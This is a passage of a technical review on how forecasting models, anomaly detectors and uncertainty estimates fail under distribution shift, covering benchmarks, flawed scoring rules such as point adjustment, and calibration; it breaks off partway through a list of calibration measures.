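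As the test frequencies moved away from the training band, the nonlinear models' frequency errors grew, while the linear models' stayed fairly flat. Haque and colleagues found that the linear models had collapsed to predicting a simple oscillation or the overall average, whatever the input, so they were about as wrong before the shift as after it. The errors in their predicted values did rise sharply on signals with a trend, so a user who looked only at frequency or phase would have wrongly concluded that the linear models were robust to the shift.

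A linear model has trouble here because it uses the same weights for every window, while the right weights depend on the frequency. Each value of a pure sine wave equals the previous value times 2cos(2πfΔ), minus the value before that, where f is the frequency and Δ is the time between readings. A linear model can be exact for a limited number of frequencies but only approximate over a continuous range. A nonlinear model can in effect estimate the frequency first and adjust its weights.

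After a shift, a model that collapses to a flat line can have a lower squared error than one that keeps oscillating at the wrong frequency. For a sine wave of amplitude A, a flat line through the middle has a mean squared error of A²/2. A wave with the right amplitude but the wrong frequency has an error of A² over a long horizon, because it is out of step with the signal as often as it is in step. A frequency error of just 0.05 cycles per second puts the forecast half a cycle out after 10 seconds.

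On the Lorenz system, Chronos-2's error grew only 1.7-fold between 64 and 192 steps, compared with 8.6-fold for Fern, but Chronos-2's error was already 41 times higher at 64 steps. In the rain-gauge study, about 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. One of the Chronos models and a forecast of no rain at all both scored 0.6398 on a common accuracy measure. Yang and colleagues recommend checking that a score changes with the model before reporting it.

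### Simple patterns and early warnings

Foundation models can also fail on patterns that a person could continue by eye. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai on 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and pure noise. The models received 208 values and forecast the next 48.

On trends and regular cycles, the forecasts were biased towards the historical mean. Unbiased forecasts would fall on the same side of the actual value as the mean about half the time, but Toto's did so in 66% of cases, Chronos-2's in 69% and Moirai's in 80%. These percentages show how consistent the direction of error was, but not its size, because small and large misses count equally. The clearest failures were on exponential growth, where the forecasts rose too slowly, which is dangerous when monitoring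 a bearing whose temperature is running away.

The study also tested leading indicators, which are other series that change before the target does and so can reveal drift early. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so the input contained the whole answer. On random walks, adding the copy reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. When the researchers instead supplied the future values through Chronos-2's input for known future information, it forecast almost perfectly.

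Training can teach the model to use such a series, at least partly. Fine-tuning on this task alone cut the error relative to simple baselines by 24%, but fine-tuning on all 28 processes at once helped only slightly.

The result was milder on real data. Water passing one gauge on the Delaware River reaches another, 100 miles away, about 14 hours later. When the upstream gauge was added as an input, the scaled error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on the river data, fell from 8.82 to 6.69, while Chronos-2's fell from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 still forecast the river well, with almost the same error as DLinear, but it would have been slow to react to a flood already visible upstream.

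### Injected faults

Two recent benchmarks corrupt the readings in the context window but leave the outcomes alone. A model does well if it forecasts the true future from a faulty history. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 models on six datasets with four kinds of fault, each at five levels of severity:

- a brief spike or shift whose timing is also distorted
- a shock that breaks the usual relations between channels
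- a false change of regime, with blocks of missing data around it
- a sensor fault that spreads to other channels

The first two kinds raised the typical error by at most 18% for every model. The last two produced all 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold. The table shows mean squared errors over all four kinds. Its ratio is an average over datasets, so dividing the two preceding columns gives a different value.

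| Model | Clean input | Faulty input | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 263 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Repeat last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accurate models tend to be fragile, and that foundation models are the most fragile. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was −0.54. However, they rank robustness by the relative increase in error, which penalises models whose error is small to begin with. The faults are also extreme, since even forecasting by repeating the last value became about 106 times worse.

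The third kind of fault is the hardest to interpret. The benchmark rewrites the end of the context window as if a new regime had begun, then scores the forecast against the old regime. A forecaster that quickly follows a real change will fail this test. As with the pump's 10 °C jump, the readings alone can't show whether a forecaster should follow the change or ignore it. Instance normalisation always follows the level. An LSTM does nearly the opposite, because its internal values stay between −1 and 1, which limits how far an extreme input can move the forecast. This protects it from false readings, but it may miss a real change outside the training range.

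Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested eight milder faults in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*: drift, weakened signals, noise, spikes, two timing errors, stuck sensors and missing data. Every fault except missing data affected at most half the channels. The table shows each model's mean squared error on clean data, then its error under the fault that was worst for that model.

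| Dataset | Chronos-2 | GRU, a recurrent network | PatchTST | Repeat last value or day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing air quality | 0.349 → 0.429 | 0.281 → 0.352 | 0.338 → 0.465 | 0.353 → 0.477 |
| Wind turbine | 0.401 → 0.466 | 0.346 → 0.368 | 0.354 → 0.426 | 0.389 → 0.514 |
| ETTh1 | 0.496 → 0.718 | 0.664 → 0.707 | 0.431 → 0.566 | 0.634 → 0.817 |
| Traffic | 0.602 → 1.150 | 0.726 → 0.932 | 0.453 → 0.759 | 1.270 → 1.537 |

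In this test, the worst fault raised Chronos-2's error by 16% to 91%, not several hundredfold. The size of such increases depends mainly on how severe the designers made the faults, so it can't be used to estimate failure in a real plant. The ranking of the models is more useful. On ETTh1, GRU had the smallest relative increase in error, but PatchTST still had a lower error than GRU on faulty data because its error on clean data was much lower.

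Versions of the same model can also have similar clean accuracy but differ greatly in their sensitivity to faults. Windmann and colleagues trained and tuned PatchTST three times on the Beijing data. The clean errors were between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst fault multiplied the error by 1.35 and 1.38 in two versions and by 3.46 in the third. Adding instance normalisation to other networks increased their average sensitivity to faults on all four datasets, even where it improved clean accuracy.

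### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests forecasting beyond the training range, because past data contain no value as extreme. Neural weather models learn from decades of reconstructed global weather, and several match or beat weather services' physics-based models on average scores. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The neural models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

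*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) isolates the cause by comparing two versions of the neural model FourCastNet, one trained on all the data and the other without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. A version trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin kept some skill there, so it could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This suggests that broad training data help with an event that is new to one place, but much less with an event that is new everywhere. Both studies tested models that are now several years old, and newer ones may do better.

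### The dispute over foundation models

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (August 2026), the statistician Rob Hyndman, co-author of a widely used forecasting textbook, argues that pretrained models have not yet been shown to be more accurate in general. He accepts that they make forecasting much easier for organisations without statistical expertise. But he says that many papers compare new models with poorly implemented statistical methods, or with none, and that leaderboards suffer from leakage and average over series that a given business doesn't have.

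The best recent results make the models hard to dismiss. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits benchmark series into eight groups by structure. In every group, six foundation models had between 0.51 and 0.80 times the error of a baseline that repeats the last season, on short forecasts from GIFT-Eval. TimesFM 3.0 came first in at least five of the eight groups on every set of tasks, so its lead doesn't come from a few easy kinds of series. This answers part of the objection about averages. But the baseline is weak, and the comparison doesn't show whether a well-tuned statistical model would come close.

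The fault benchmarks contain some evidence on that point. On clean data in TS-Fault, an older version of TimesFM ranked second of 21 models, with a squared error of 0.516. Two classical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, had errors of about 1, but each was fitted to a single window of 336 values and neither was combined with other methods. Hyndman criticises this kind of comparison. A small linear network trained on each dataset came close to TimesFM, with an error of 0.540. In the sensor-fault study, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as repeating the last value on air quality and slightly less accurate on wind power.

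The models seem to be strong general forecasters whose advantage over a simple, well-fitted model can disappear on a particular series. Hyndman advises testing them on one's own data by forecasting from many successive dates, each time using only earlier values. For the pump, such a test would cover only the repairs that took place. Engineers can extend it by adding artificial jumps to the readings, once shifting the later outcomes by the same amount and once leaving them unchanged.

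## Anomaly detectors when normal behaviour changes

A forecaster that handles a repair badly gives poor forecasts until readings from after the repair fill its context window. If the plant also uses the forecaster to detect faults, each poor forecast can set off an alarm, because the anomaly score is the network's forecast error. The score can therefore rise because the machine is failing or because the network is out of date.

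### How drift changes the alarm rate

*A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* applies the three-sigma rule to the residual, which is the reading minus the forecast. The rule raises an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from its training average.

Suppose the plant now records the bearing temperature once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and the forecast errors are Gaussian. With no fault at all, the three-sigma rule gives these alarms:

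| Forecast errors in service | Readings that raise an alarm | Alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.27% | 4 |
| Mean shifted by one standard deviation | 2.28% | 33 |
| Spread doubled | 13.4% | 192 |
| Spread halved | almost none | 0 |

After the mean shifts, one alarm limit is only two standard deviations from the new mean. After the standard deviation doubles, both limits are 1.5 new standard deviations from the mean, and an operator gets an alarm every seven or eight minutes.

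Because the spread of the errors has halved, the old threshold is now too loose. A fault that shifts the errors by two of the old standard deviations now shifts them by four of the new ones, yet the old threshold catches only 2.3% of the faulty readings. A threshold recalculated from the new errors would catch 84%.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the three-standard-deviation rule is applied to signed or absolute residuals. The pseudocode in the same study uses absolute residuals. For Gaussian errors, that would flag about 0.9% of normal readings, or 13 a day instead of the 4 expected with signed residuals.

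A detector's accuracy usually depends more on its forecaster than on its threshold rule. The study scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags). On 58 series from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, F1 ranged from 0.344 to 0.688 across four forecasters but only from 0.621 to 0.688 across threshold rules. A better threshold is therefore unlikely to make up for a forecaster that drift has made inaccurate.

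### Faults with a low score

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by reproducing a fault too well. Reconstruction-based detectors often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each window into a few numbers and rebuilds the window from them. In the earlier example, every clean day of hourly temperatures is a constant level plus a daily wave, so a linear autoencoder can describe it with three numbers and rebuild it exactly. If the bearing overheats by 10 °C for one hour, the network can rebuild only an eighth of the spike's energy, and the day's anomaly score, the mean squared error, is 3.6 °C². If the bearing overheats by 10 °C all day, only the level changes, so the network rebuilds the day perfectly and the score is zero.

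A nonlinear autoencoder may not behave this way at unfamiliar temperatures. But it is trained only on normal windows, so its loss does not penalise it for reconstructing abnormal ones accurately. A forecasting-based detector that uses instance normalisation has a similar weakness, because a lasting change of level no longer affects the anomaly score once the change fills the context window.

Detectors that keep updating themselves can learn to treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose a detector compares a bearing's hourly temperature readings with a running average of past readings, gives each new reading a weight of 5%, and raises an alarm at a difference of 6 °C, or three standard deviations of the noise. If the bearing warms by r degrees an hour, the average settles r/0.05, or 20r, degrees below the temperature. At 0.1 °C an hour, the difference is 2 °C. With independent noise, that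 produces about one alarm every two days, even after ten days, when a bearing that started at 60 °C has reached 84 °C. A detector that compared each reading with a fixed 60 °C, using the same 6 °C threshold, would be raising an alarm in half of all hours by the middle of the third day.

With a weight of 1%, the detector would catch this fault, because the average would eventually trail by 10 °C. But after a harmless jump of 10 °C, the difference would take about 51 hours to fall below the threshold, compared with 10 hours at a weight of 5%.

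Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Every Ripple*, argue that fixed thresholds fail because the same anomaly score can be normal in one regime and abnormal in another. For example, large payments are ordinary during the holidays but suspicious in other weeks. Their detector, DyMETER, combines an autoencoder trained on past data with a second network that adjusts the autoencoder's parameters for each input, and it recalculates the alarm threshold from recent scores. They report that it outperforms other self-updating detectors. If a fault develops slowly enough, its scores could still be counted as normal and raise the threshold.

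### Ten years of network traffic

Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) found in *AnoShift*, an early benchmark, that a detector can end up ranking attacks as more normal than ordinary data. They used records of connections to decoy computers at Kyoto University from 2006 to 2015, training detectors on the first five years and testing them on held-out connections from those years and on two later periods. The scores below are ROC-AUC values, the percentage chance that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal connection, so guessing gives 50.

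| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| Deep SVDD, a neural network | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| BERT, a transformer | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Isolation forest, based on random trees | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| COPOD, a statistical method | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

In the last period, the autoencoder gave the normal connection a higher anomaly score than the attack in 80% of pairs. Reversing its ranking would have produced a good detector, but no one could have known this without labels. Dragoi and colleagues measured the distances between the data from different years and found that late normal traffic had moved far from the training data, while late attacks resembled the normal traffic of the training years. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic (internet address lookups) rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

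Deep SVDD was the best method in the table before the shift, and the usual test on data from the training years did not reveal its later failure. Dragoi and colleagues also trained the transformer year by year, with each new version learning partly from the previous one's outputs. This improved ROC-AUC by about 3% on average over ordinary training. The training data ended in 2010, so the experiment doesn't show what updating the model during the later shift would have achieved.

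The dataset is an unusual test of anomaly detection. Almost all traffic to a decoy computer is hostile, so 89.5% of the connections count as anomalies. Each record also describes one connection rather than a stretch of a continuous signal. A complete reversal of the ranking may be less likely for a machine whose faults don't resemble its old normal behaviour.

### Why the data cannot settle the question at once

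When a bearing's temperature reading jumps by 10 °C, the first new reading can be equally likely with a fault or a harmless change of thermometer. By Bayes' rule, that reading then doesn't change the odds of a fault. If the plant has nine thermometer changes for every overheating bearing, the chance of a fault is still 10%.

No alarm rule can avoid this problem. Suppose a rule raises an alarm with probability a for these readings. It gives a false alarm with probability a if the thermometer changed and misses the fault with probability 1 − a if the bearing is hot. The two error rates add up to one, however much data we use to build the rule.

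Later readings help distinguish two possible causes of a change if the causes affect those readings differently, for example when an electrical fault lasts a few minutes and a new operating mode lasts for weeks. But a steadily hot bearing and a miscalibrated thermometer can produce the same readings indefinitely, so the engineer needs other information to distinguish them, such as a second sensor or the maintenance log. Statistical drift detectors have the same limit because they test whether the distribution has changed, not whether the change is harmful.

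Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call this problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity". They add that recurring anomalies can look regular enough to pass for a new normal pattern. Their method, AnDri, looks for drift and anomalies together. It uses clustering instead of a neural network and works as follows:

1. It groups training windows that are similar in shape and close in time. The average of each group becomes a normal pattern, so a pattern that is common for one week and rare over the year can still count as normal.
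2. Each pattern gets a distance limit, set at the mean plus three standard deviations of its members' distances from it, and a minimum frequency.
3. In service, a pattern is active only if enough recent windows match it. The anomaly score is the distance from the current window to the nearest active pattern.
4. If no pattern is active, AnDri clusters the recent windows. A group that is large enough and unlike the known patterns becomes a new normal pattern. Otherwise, the current window gets the maximum score.

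An anomaly that resembles an inactive pattern therefore still gets a high score, unless it recurs often enough to activate the pattern. The first windows after a real change also get high scores, because the new pattern isn't active yet. Park and colleagues describe these false alarms as inherent to real-time detection. In their worked example, delaying each report by one window removes two of them. A long-lasting fault can still become a normal pattern, because it may form a large and distinct group, as a new operating mode would.

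In tests on hourly motorway traffic, AnDri had a ROC-AUC of 82, compared with 75 for SAND, another clustering method, and 31 for TranAD, a transformer. During drift in the single-channel datasets, AnDri found about as many anomalies as SAND, and Park and colleagues report that its false-alarm rate was 76% lower on average. On multichannel server data, AnDri scored 89, slightly below CANDI, a neural detector that adapts to likely false alarms, which scored 91.

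The evaluation somewhat favours AnDri's idea of normality, because the traffic labels come from a rule that already allows for weekends, seasons and holidays, the local patterns that AnDri looks for. AnDri's absolute performance was also modest, with an F1 of 0.38 on traffic even when the best threshold was chosen after the fact.

### Labels and scoring rules that flatter detectors

Comparisons of detectors depend on labels marking which readings are anomalous, and these labels are often poor. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found at least one of four flaws in most of the series in popular benchmarks, including Numenta's. They concluded that much of the apparent progress might be an illusion. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, list the flaws as anomalies that are trivial to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels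 and anomalies concentrated near the end of a series. In one series, only one of two similar spikes is labelled.

Anomalies near the end of a test series are a particular problem for research on drift. An outdated detector may give higher anomaly scores as time passes, even if it has learned nothing about faults. If the faults come last, these rising scores count as successful detection.

For years, a scoring rule called point adjustment made the results even less reliable. If a detector flags any reading within a labelled anomaly, the rule counts the whole anomaly as detected. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the original reasoning was that one alarm is enough for an operator to inspect the segment and find the rest.

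Even random alarms tend to hit a long anomaly at least once. Suppose a fault lasts 100 minutes of a day, and a detector flags 3% of all minutes at random. It has a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. On a typical day, it flags three minutes of the fault and 40 normal minutes, for an F1 of 0.04. Point adjustment then counts all 100 fault minutes as detected, which raises recall to 100%, precision to 71% and F1 to 0.83.

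*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites an experiment showing the same effect on real benchmarks, where random scores had the best adjusted F1 on most datasets and the worst F1 without adjustment. Point adjustment can also reverse a comparison. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) tested an autoencoder on the KPI dataset before and after training. Training raised F1 from 0.463 to 0.524 with point adjustment but lowered it from 0.229 to 0.212 without it.

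One fix, called PA%K, credits a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K per cent of it. With K at 20, the random detector above would need 20 hits and would almost never get them. Other replacements measure how close alarms are to an anomaly, or combine results across all thresholds. AUC-PR, for example, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies.

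*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement metrics with no-skill detectors, such as one that outputs random scores. The table gives the share of 250 series on which these detectors scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are versions of ROC-AUC and AUC-PR that tolerate small timing errors.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
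| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation F1, based on closeness in time | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the measures are reasonably reliable if researchers report a single run, but some inflate quickly if they try many random starting points and report the best result. Each of these series has only one labelled anomaly, so the ROC-AUC of random scores varies widely around 50, and the best of many attempts can be high. The AUC-PR of random scores stays near the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34% here, and repeated attempts hardly raise it. On the Numenta benchmark, however, a precision-recall measure also became easy to inflate after many attempts.

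Liu and Paparrizos built a replacement benchmark, TSB-AD, with 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four people checked the series for flaws, with help from existing detectors. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR as the measure. Simple networks and statistical methods often did better than elaborate networks, although neural networks were promising on multichannel data and foundation models on single abnormal readings. The selection may favour existing methods, because Liu and Paparrizos chose some of the single-channel series from larger datasets by keeping those on which current detectors scored well.

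Newer work has started to follow these recommendations. *PaAno* (2026) proposes a detector based on short patches of a series and evaluates it on TSB-AD without point adjustment. *TAB* (2025) is another benchmark meant to correct flaws in datasets and test procedures. However, *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that labels in practice are often imprecise, which biases any score computed from them.

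Averaging results over varied datasets can also hide how little a complicated method adds. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that counts how many of an observation's features fall outside the middle 90% of the training values. It ranked second of five methods on a large benchmark of mostly tabular data, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the neural networks. The researchers propose comparing methods separately for each group of applications with similar requirements.

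### Fixed and self-updating detectors compared

*In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) presents StrAD, the largest comparison of fixed and self-updating detectors. It uses the multichannel part of TSB-AD, which has 200 real series from 17 datasets, and reserves 20 of the series for tuning. Nineteen methods, nine of them neural networks, trained on the start of each series and then stayed fixed. Ten others kept updating as data arrived, and most of these maintain simple structures such as counts, trees or distances to recent readings.

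The fixed methods were more accurate, with a mean AUC-PR of 0.281 compared with 0.171 for the self-updating methods, a lead of 64%. These averages cover the 142 series, from 15 datasets, that had enough training data to be tested again with less of it. With half the training data, the lead narrowed to 47%, mainly because the self-updating methods improved to 0.184. The fixed methods fell slightly, to 0.270.

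The best fixed method was a convolutional network that forecasts the next reading. SWKNN, which measures distances to recent readings, was the only self-updating method in the top half of the ranking. Seven of the bottom ten methods were self-updating.

Parrino and colleagues then looked for series with strong drift, where updating should help most. They split each channel into batches as long as its training data and made a histogram of the values in each batch. For every pair of batches, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical histograms P and Q and grows as they overlap less:

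JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A), where A = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖A) is the average of log(P/A) over values drawn from P. They scored each pair of batches by the highest divergence in any channel, ranked the series by their highest score, and kept the top 75, though the counts they list for each dataset add up to 73. They call these changes concept drift, but the procedure uses only the readings, so it can't show whether the relation between readings and faults has changed.

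The selection also leaves out changes that matter to a residual-based detector. In a synthetic check, a fourfold increase in noise produced a divergence of about 0.3, well below the 0.65 that the selected series reached. Parrino and colleagues consider this correct because they want to exclude mere changes in noise. But if forecast errors also grew fourfold, the three-sigma detector on the pump would flag 45% of normal readings. A series can be selected even if only one channel drifts. In the server dataset, only 13% of channels drifted on average, so a detector could still rely on many stable ones.

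On the drift subset, the self-updating methods lost less accuracy than the fixed ones. Seven of the ten had smaller losses than 70% of the fixed methods. Parrino and colleagues also compared the four best methods of each kind by type of drift. The two groups performed almost equally on series with abrupt changes, periodic changes or irregular wandering. On series with continuous drift, the fixed methods still led, but by half as much as on series without drift. Across the whole drift subset, the most accurate methods were still overwhelmingly fixed.

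Drift therefore removed much of the fixed methods' advantage without reversing it. The exact effect of drift is uncertain because the two groups of series come from different sources. For example, the group without strong drift includes 44 series from two medical datasets that have no series in the drift group, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of signal rather than drift.

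Parrino and colleagues' main explanation is that most self-updating methods look for single outlying readings, while real faults often appear as an unusual sequence. On series with only single-reading anomalies, the four best methods of each kind did not differ significantly. This supports the explanation, although differences are also harder to detect in a smaller set of series. Another explanation is that fast updates require simple models, which miss complicated patterns over time. For continuous drift, Parrino and colleagues suggest that a fixed network may have learned the signal's shape rather than its absolute values, so it still recognises that shape as the level slowly changes.

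If these explanations are right, the results are weak evidence about the effect of updating itself, because the fixed and self-updating methods also differ in their basic design. A direct test would run the same network with and without updates, as Fentazi and colleagues did for forecasters. Freezing a model can also reduce accuracy. Parrino and colleagues found that the isolation forest and similar methods, which normally use the whole series, lost accuracy when restricted to its opening stretch. They attribute the loss partly to drift making the old reference data obsolete.

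Self-updating methods were often much faster, which matters for network traffic and other very high-rate data. The convolutional network still scored 770 readings a second on average, far more than a bearing thermometer produces.

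## Why stated confidence is wrong under shift

A three-sigma alarm fails after a shift because engineers set its threshold from the spread of the training errors. Probabilistic forecasters have the same weakness because the width of the prediction interval they attach to each forecast also comes from past data.

### How much coverage a shift costs

Suppose a day-ahead forecaster for the pump had Gaussian errors in training, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 °C, on each side of the forecast. If the errors later have mean m and standard deviation k, both in units of the old standard deviation, the share of outcomes inside the interval is

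Φ((1.645 − m)/k) − Φ((−1.645 − m)/k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For 80% and 99% intervals, 1.282 and 2.576 replace 1.645.

| Errors in service | 80% interval covers | 90% interval covers | 99% interval covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Mean moved by one standard deviation | 60% | 74% | 94% |
| Spread doubled | 48% | 59% | 80% |
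| Both | 43% | 53% | 75% |
| Spread halved | 99% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Wide intervals lose fewer percentage points of coverage, but their miss rate grows by a larger factor. If the spread doubles, the 90% interval misses about four times as many outcomes, and the 99% interval about twenty times as many. A large enough shift leaves hardly any coverage. After the bearing's 10 °C jump, the fixed-level forecaster's day-ahead predictions were 9.2 °C too low, so its 90% interval would cover about 0.2% of outcomes.

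### Noise and lack of knowledge

An outcome can differ from its forecast for two reasons. The same input window may precede different values, which is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. The training data may also leave open which function is right, as with the networks that agree between 54 and 66 °C but differ at 75 °C. This is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. If each plausible model gives a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x) for the input x, the total variance is

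Var(y|x) = average of σ²(x) + variance of μ(x)

with both terms taken over the plausible models. A single network contains no information about the second term.

Many networks have one output for μ(x) and another for σ²(x). Training minimises the Gaussian loss

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

For a given input, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of μ on the training outcomes that followed such inputs, so σ² measures how widely those outcomes scatter. There are no training outcomes at 75 °C, so the loss doesn't constrain σ² there. Quantile outputs have the same limitation, because the quantile loss is lowest when the intended share of training outcomes falls below each quantile. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) classifies both variance outputs and quantile regression as estimates of noise.

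Even the noise estimate tends to be too low, because a flexible model partly fits the noise. Suppose we fit a linear model with 50 parameters to 100 readings. Its average squared error is about half the noise variance on those readings, but 1.5 times the noise variance on new outcomes for the same inputs. A 90% interval based on the training errors would cover only about 66% of new outcomes, even without any shift. Large networks are far more flexible, and *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists variance overfitting as one of three main problems with networks that output a mean and a variance.

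Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) demonstrated both faults on artificial data in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*. They generated outcomes from a wavy curve for inputs between 0 and 10, with noise that grew with the input. Within that range, the network's mean followed the curve almost perfectly, but its variance was much too small. The variance did not grow outside the range, even though the mean was wrong there.

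### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence almost always approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a function of the form Vx + a in each. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor β, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the class scores are βVx + a. Unless two classes have identical rows in V, the highest score's lead over the others grows in proportion to β. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives that class a probability close to 1.

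Suppose a fault classifier is trained on normal windows near 60 °C and faulty ones near 70 °C, and its fault score exceeds its normal score by 0.5 × (temperature − 65). At 70 °C, it assigns a fault a probability of 92%. If a cable breaks and the thermometer reads 0 °C, it assigns a fault a probability below one in a hundred trillion. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, a reading must be twice as far from 65 °C to produce the same confidence, but the fault probability at 0 °C is still below one in ten million.

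The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Instance normalisation rules this out, since no value in a normalised window of L readings can exceed √(L−1), which is about 4.8 for a day of hourly data. A network can still be overconfident on normalised inputs, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will be.

Far from the training data, a ReLU network extends its last straight-line segment, so its prediction interval may widen, stay the same or narrow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *PI3NN* that training adjusts the width only at the training inputs. Their method starts the width at about ten times its normal value and lets training reduce it where there are data. They tested it by training on flight delays at the smallest US airports and predicting delays at the largest, where taxi times are longer. Their confidence score is the average width on the training data divided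 by the width at the new input, capped at 1. At the largest airports, the score was 0.98 for a quantile network, 0.72 for their own networks with an ordinary initial width, and 0.24 with the larger one.

The quantile network's intervals therefore hardly changed, while those from the large start became roughly four times wider. The score doesn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show whether they widened by the right amount. A later version for time series, *PI3NN-LSTM*, forecast river flow in Colorado. Its 90% intervals covered 89% of the data in a watershed where conditions resembled the training period, and became much wider in another with unusually heavy summer rain.

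Other methods also build in caution. Detlefsen and colleagues move the variance towards a preset value as inputs get farther from the training data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) trains on artificial inputs from outside the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives classifiers an extra class that dominates far from the training data. All of these methods can signal that an input is unfamiliar, but none can learn the correct width there without outcomes from the unfamiliar region.

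### What ensembles and dropout add and miss

An ensemble estimates the missing second term of the variance by measuring how much the forecasts of several networks, trained from different random starting points, differ. Suppose five networks, each with a noise standard deviation of 2 °C, forecast 70, 73, 75, 77 and 80 °C for an unfamiliar window. The variance of these means is 11.6. Adding the noise variance of 4 gives a total of 15.6, so the standard deviation almost doubles to 3.9 °C. Dropout sampling takes less computation because it uses only one network. It repeats the forecast many times with different random units switched off and treats the variation as uncertainty.

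Researchers proposed dropout sampling and ensembles in their modern form in 2016 and 2017. Detlefsen and colleagues later tested both on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, enough to calculate the true variance for each day of the year. Dropout sampling and an ordinary variance network severely underestimated that variance, while an ensemble estimated it nearly as well as the best method.

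*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on text, advertising data and images, with the images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew stronger. Ensembles generally did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training set but much less well under strong shifts, and on shifted advertising data it was worse than no correction. These results are old and cover only classification, but the mechanism behind them also applies to forecasting.

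Ensembles are weakest when all their members make the same mistake. After the crew fits a stronger cooling fan, all five networks still follow the old relation, so they make the same wrong forecast and the ensemble barely widens the interval. The same happens if every member normalises its window, because a jump in level then moves all the forecasts by the same amount. That is harmless if the outcomes moved too, but not if the pump is now close to its cut-out temperature. Disagreement between members can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but it does not reliably detect concept drift.

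### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use three measures:

- **Probabilistic calibration error (PCE).** For each quantile q from 0.1 to 0.9, take the absolute difference between q and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile, then average the nine differences. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.
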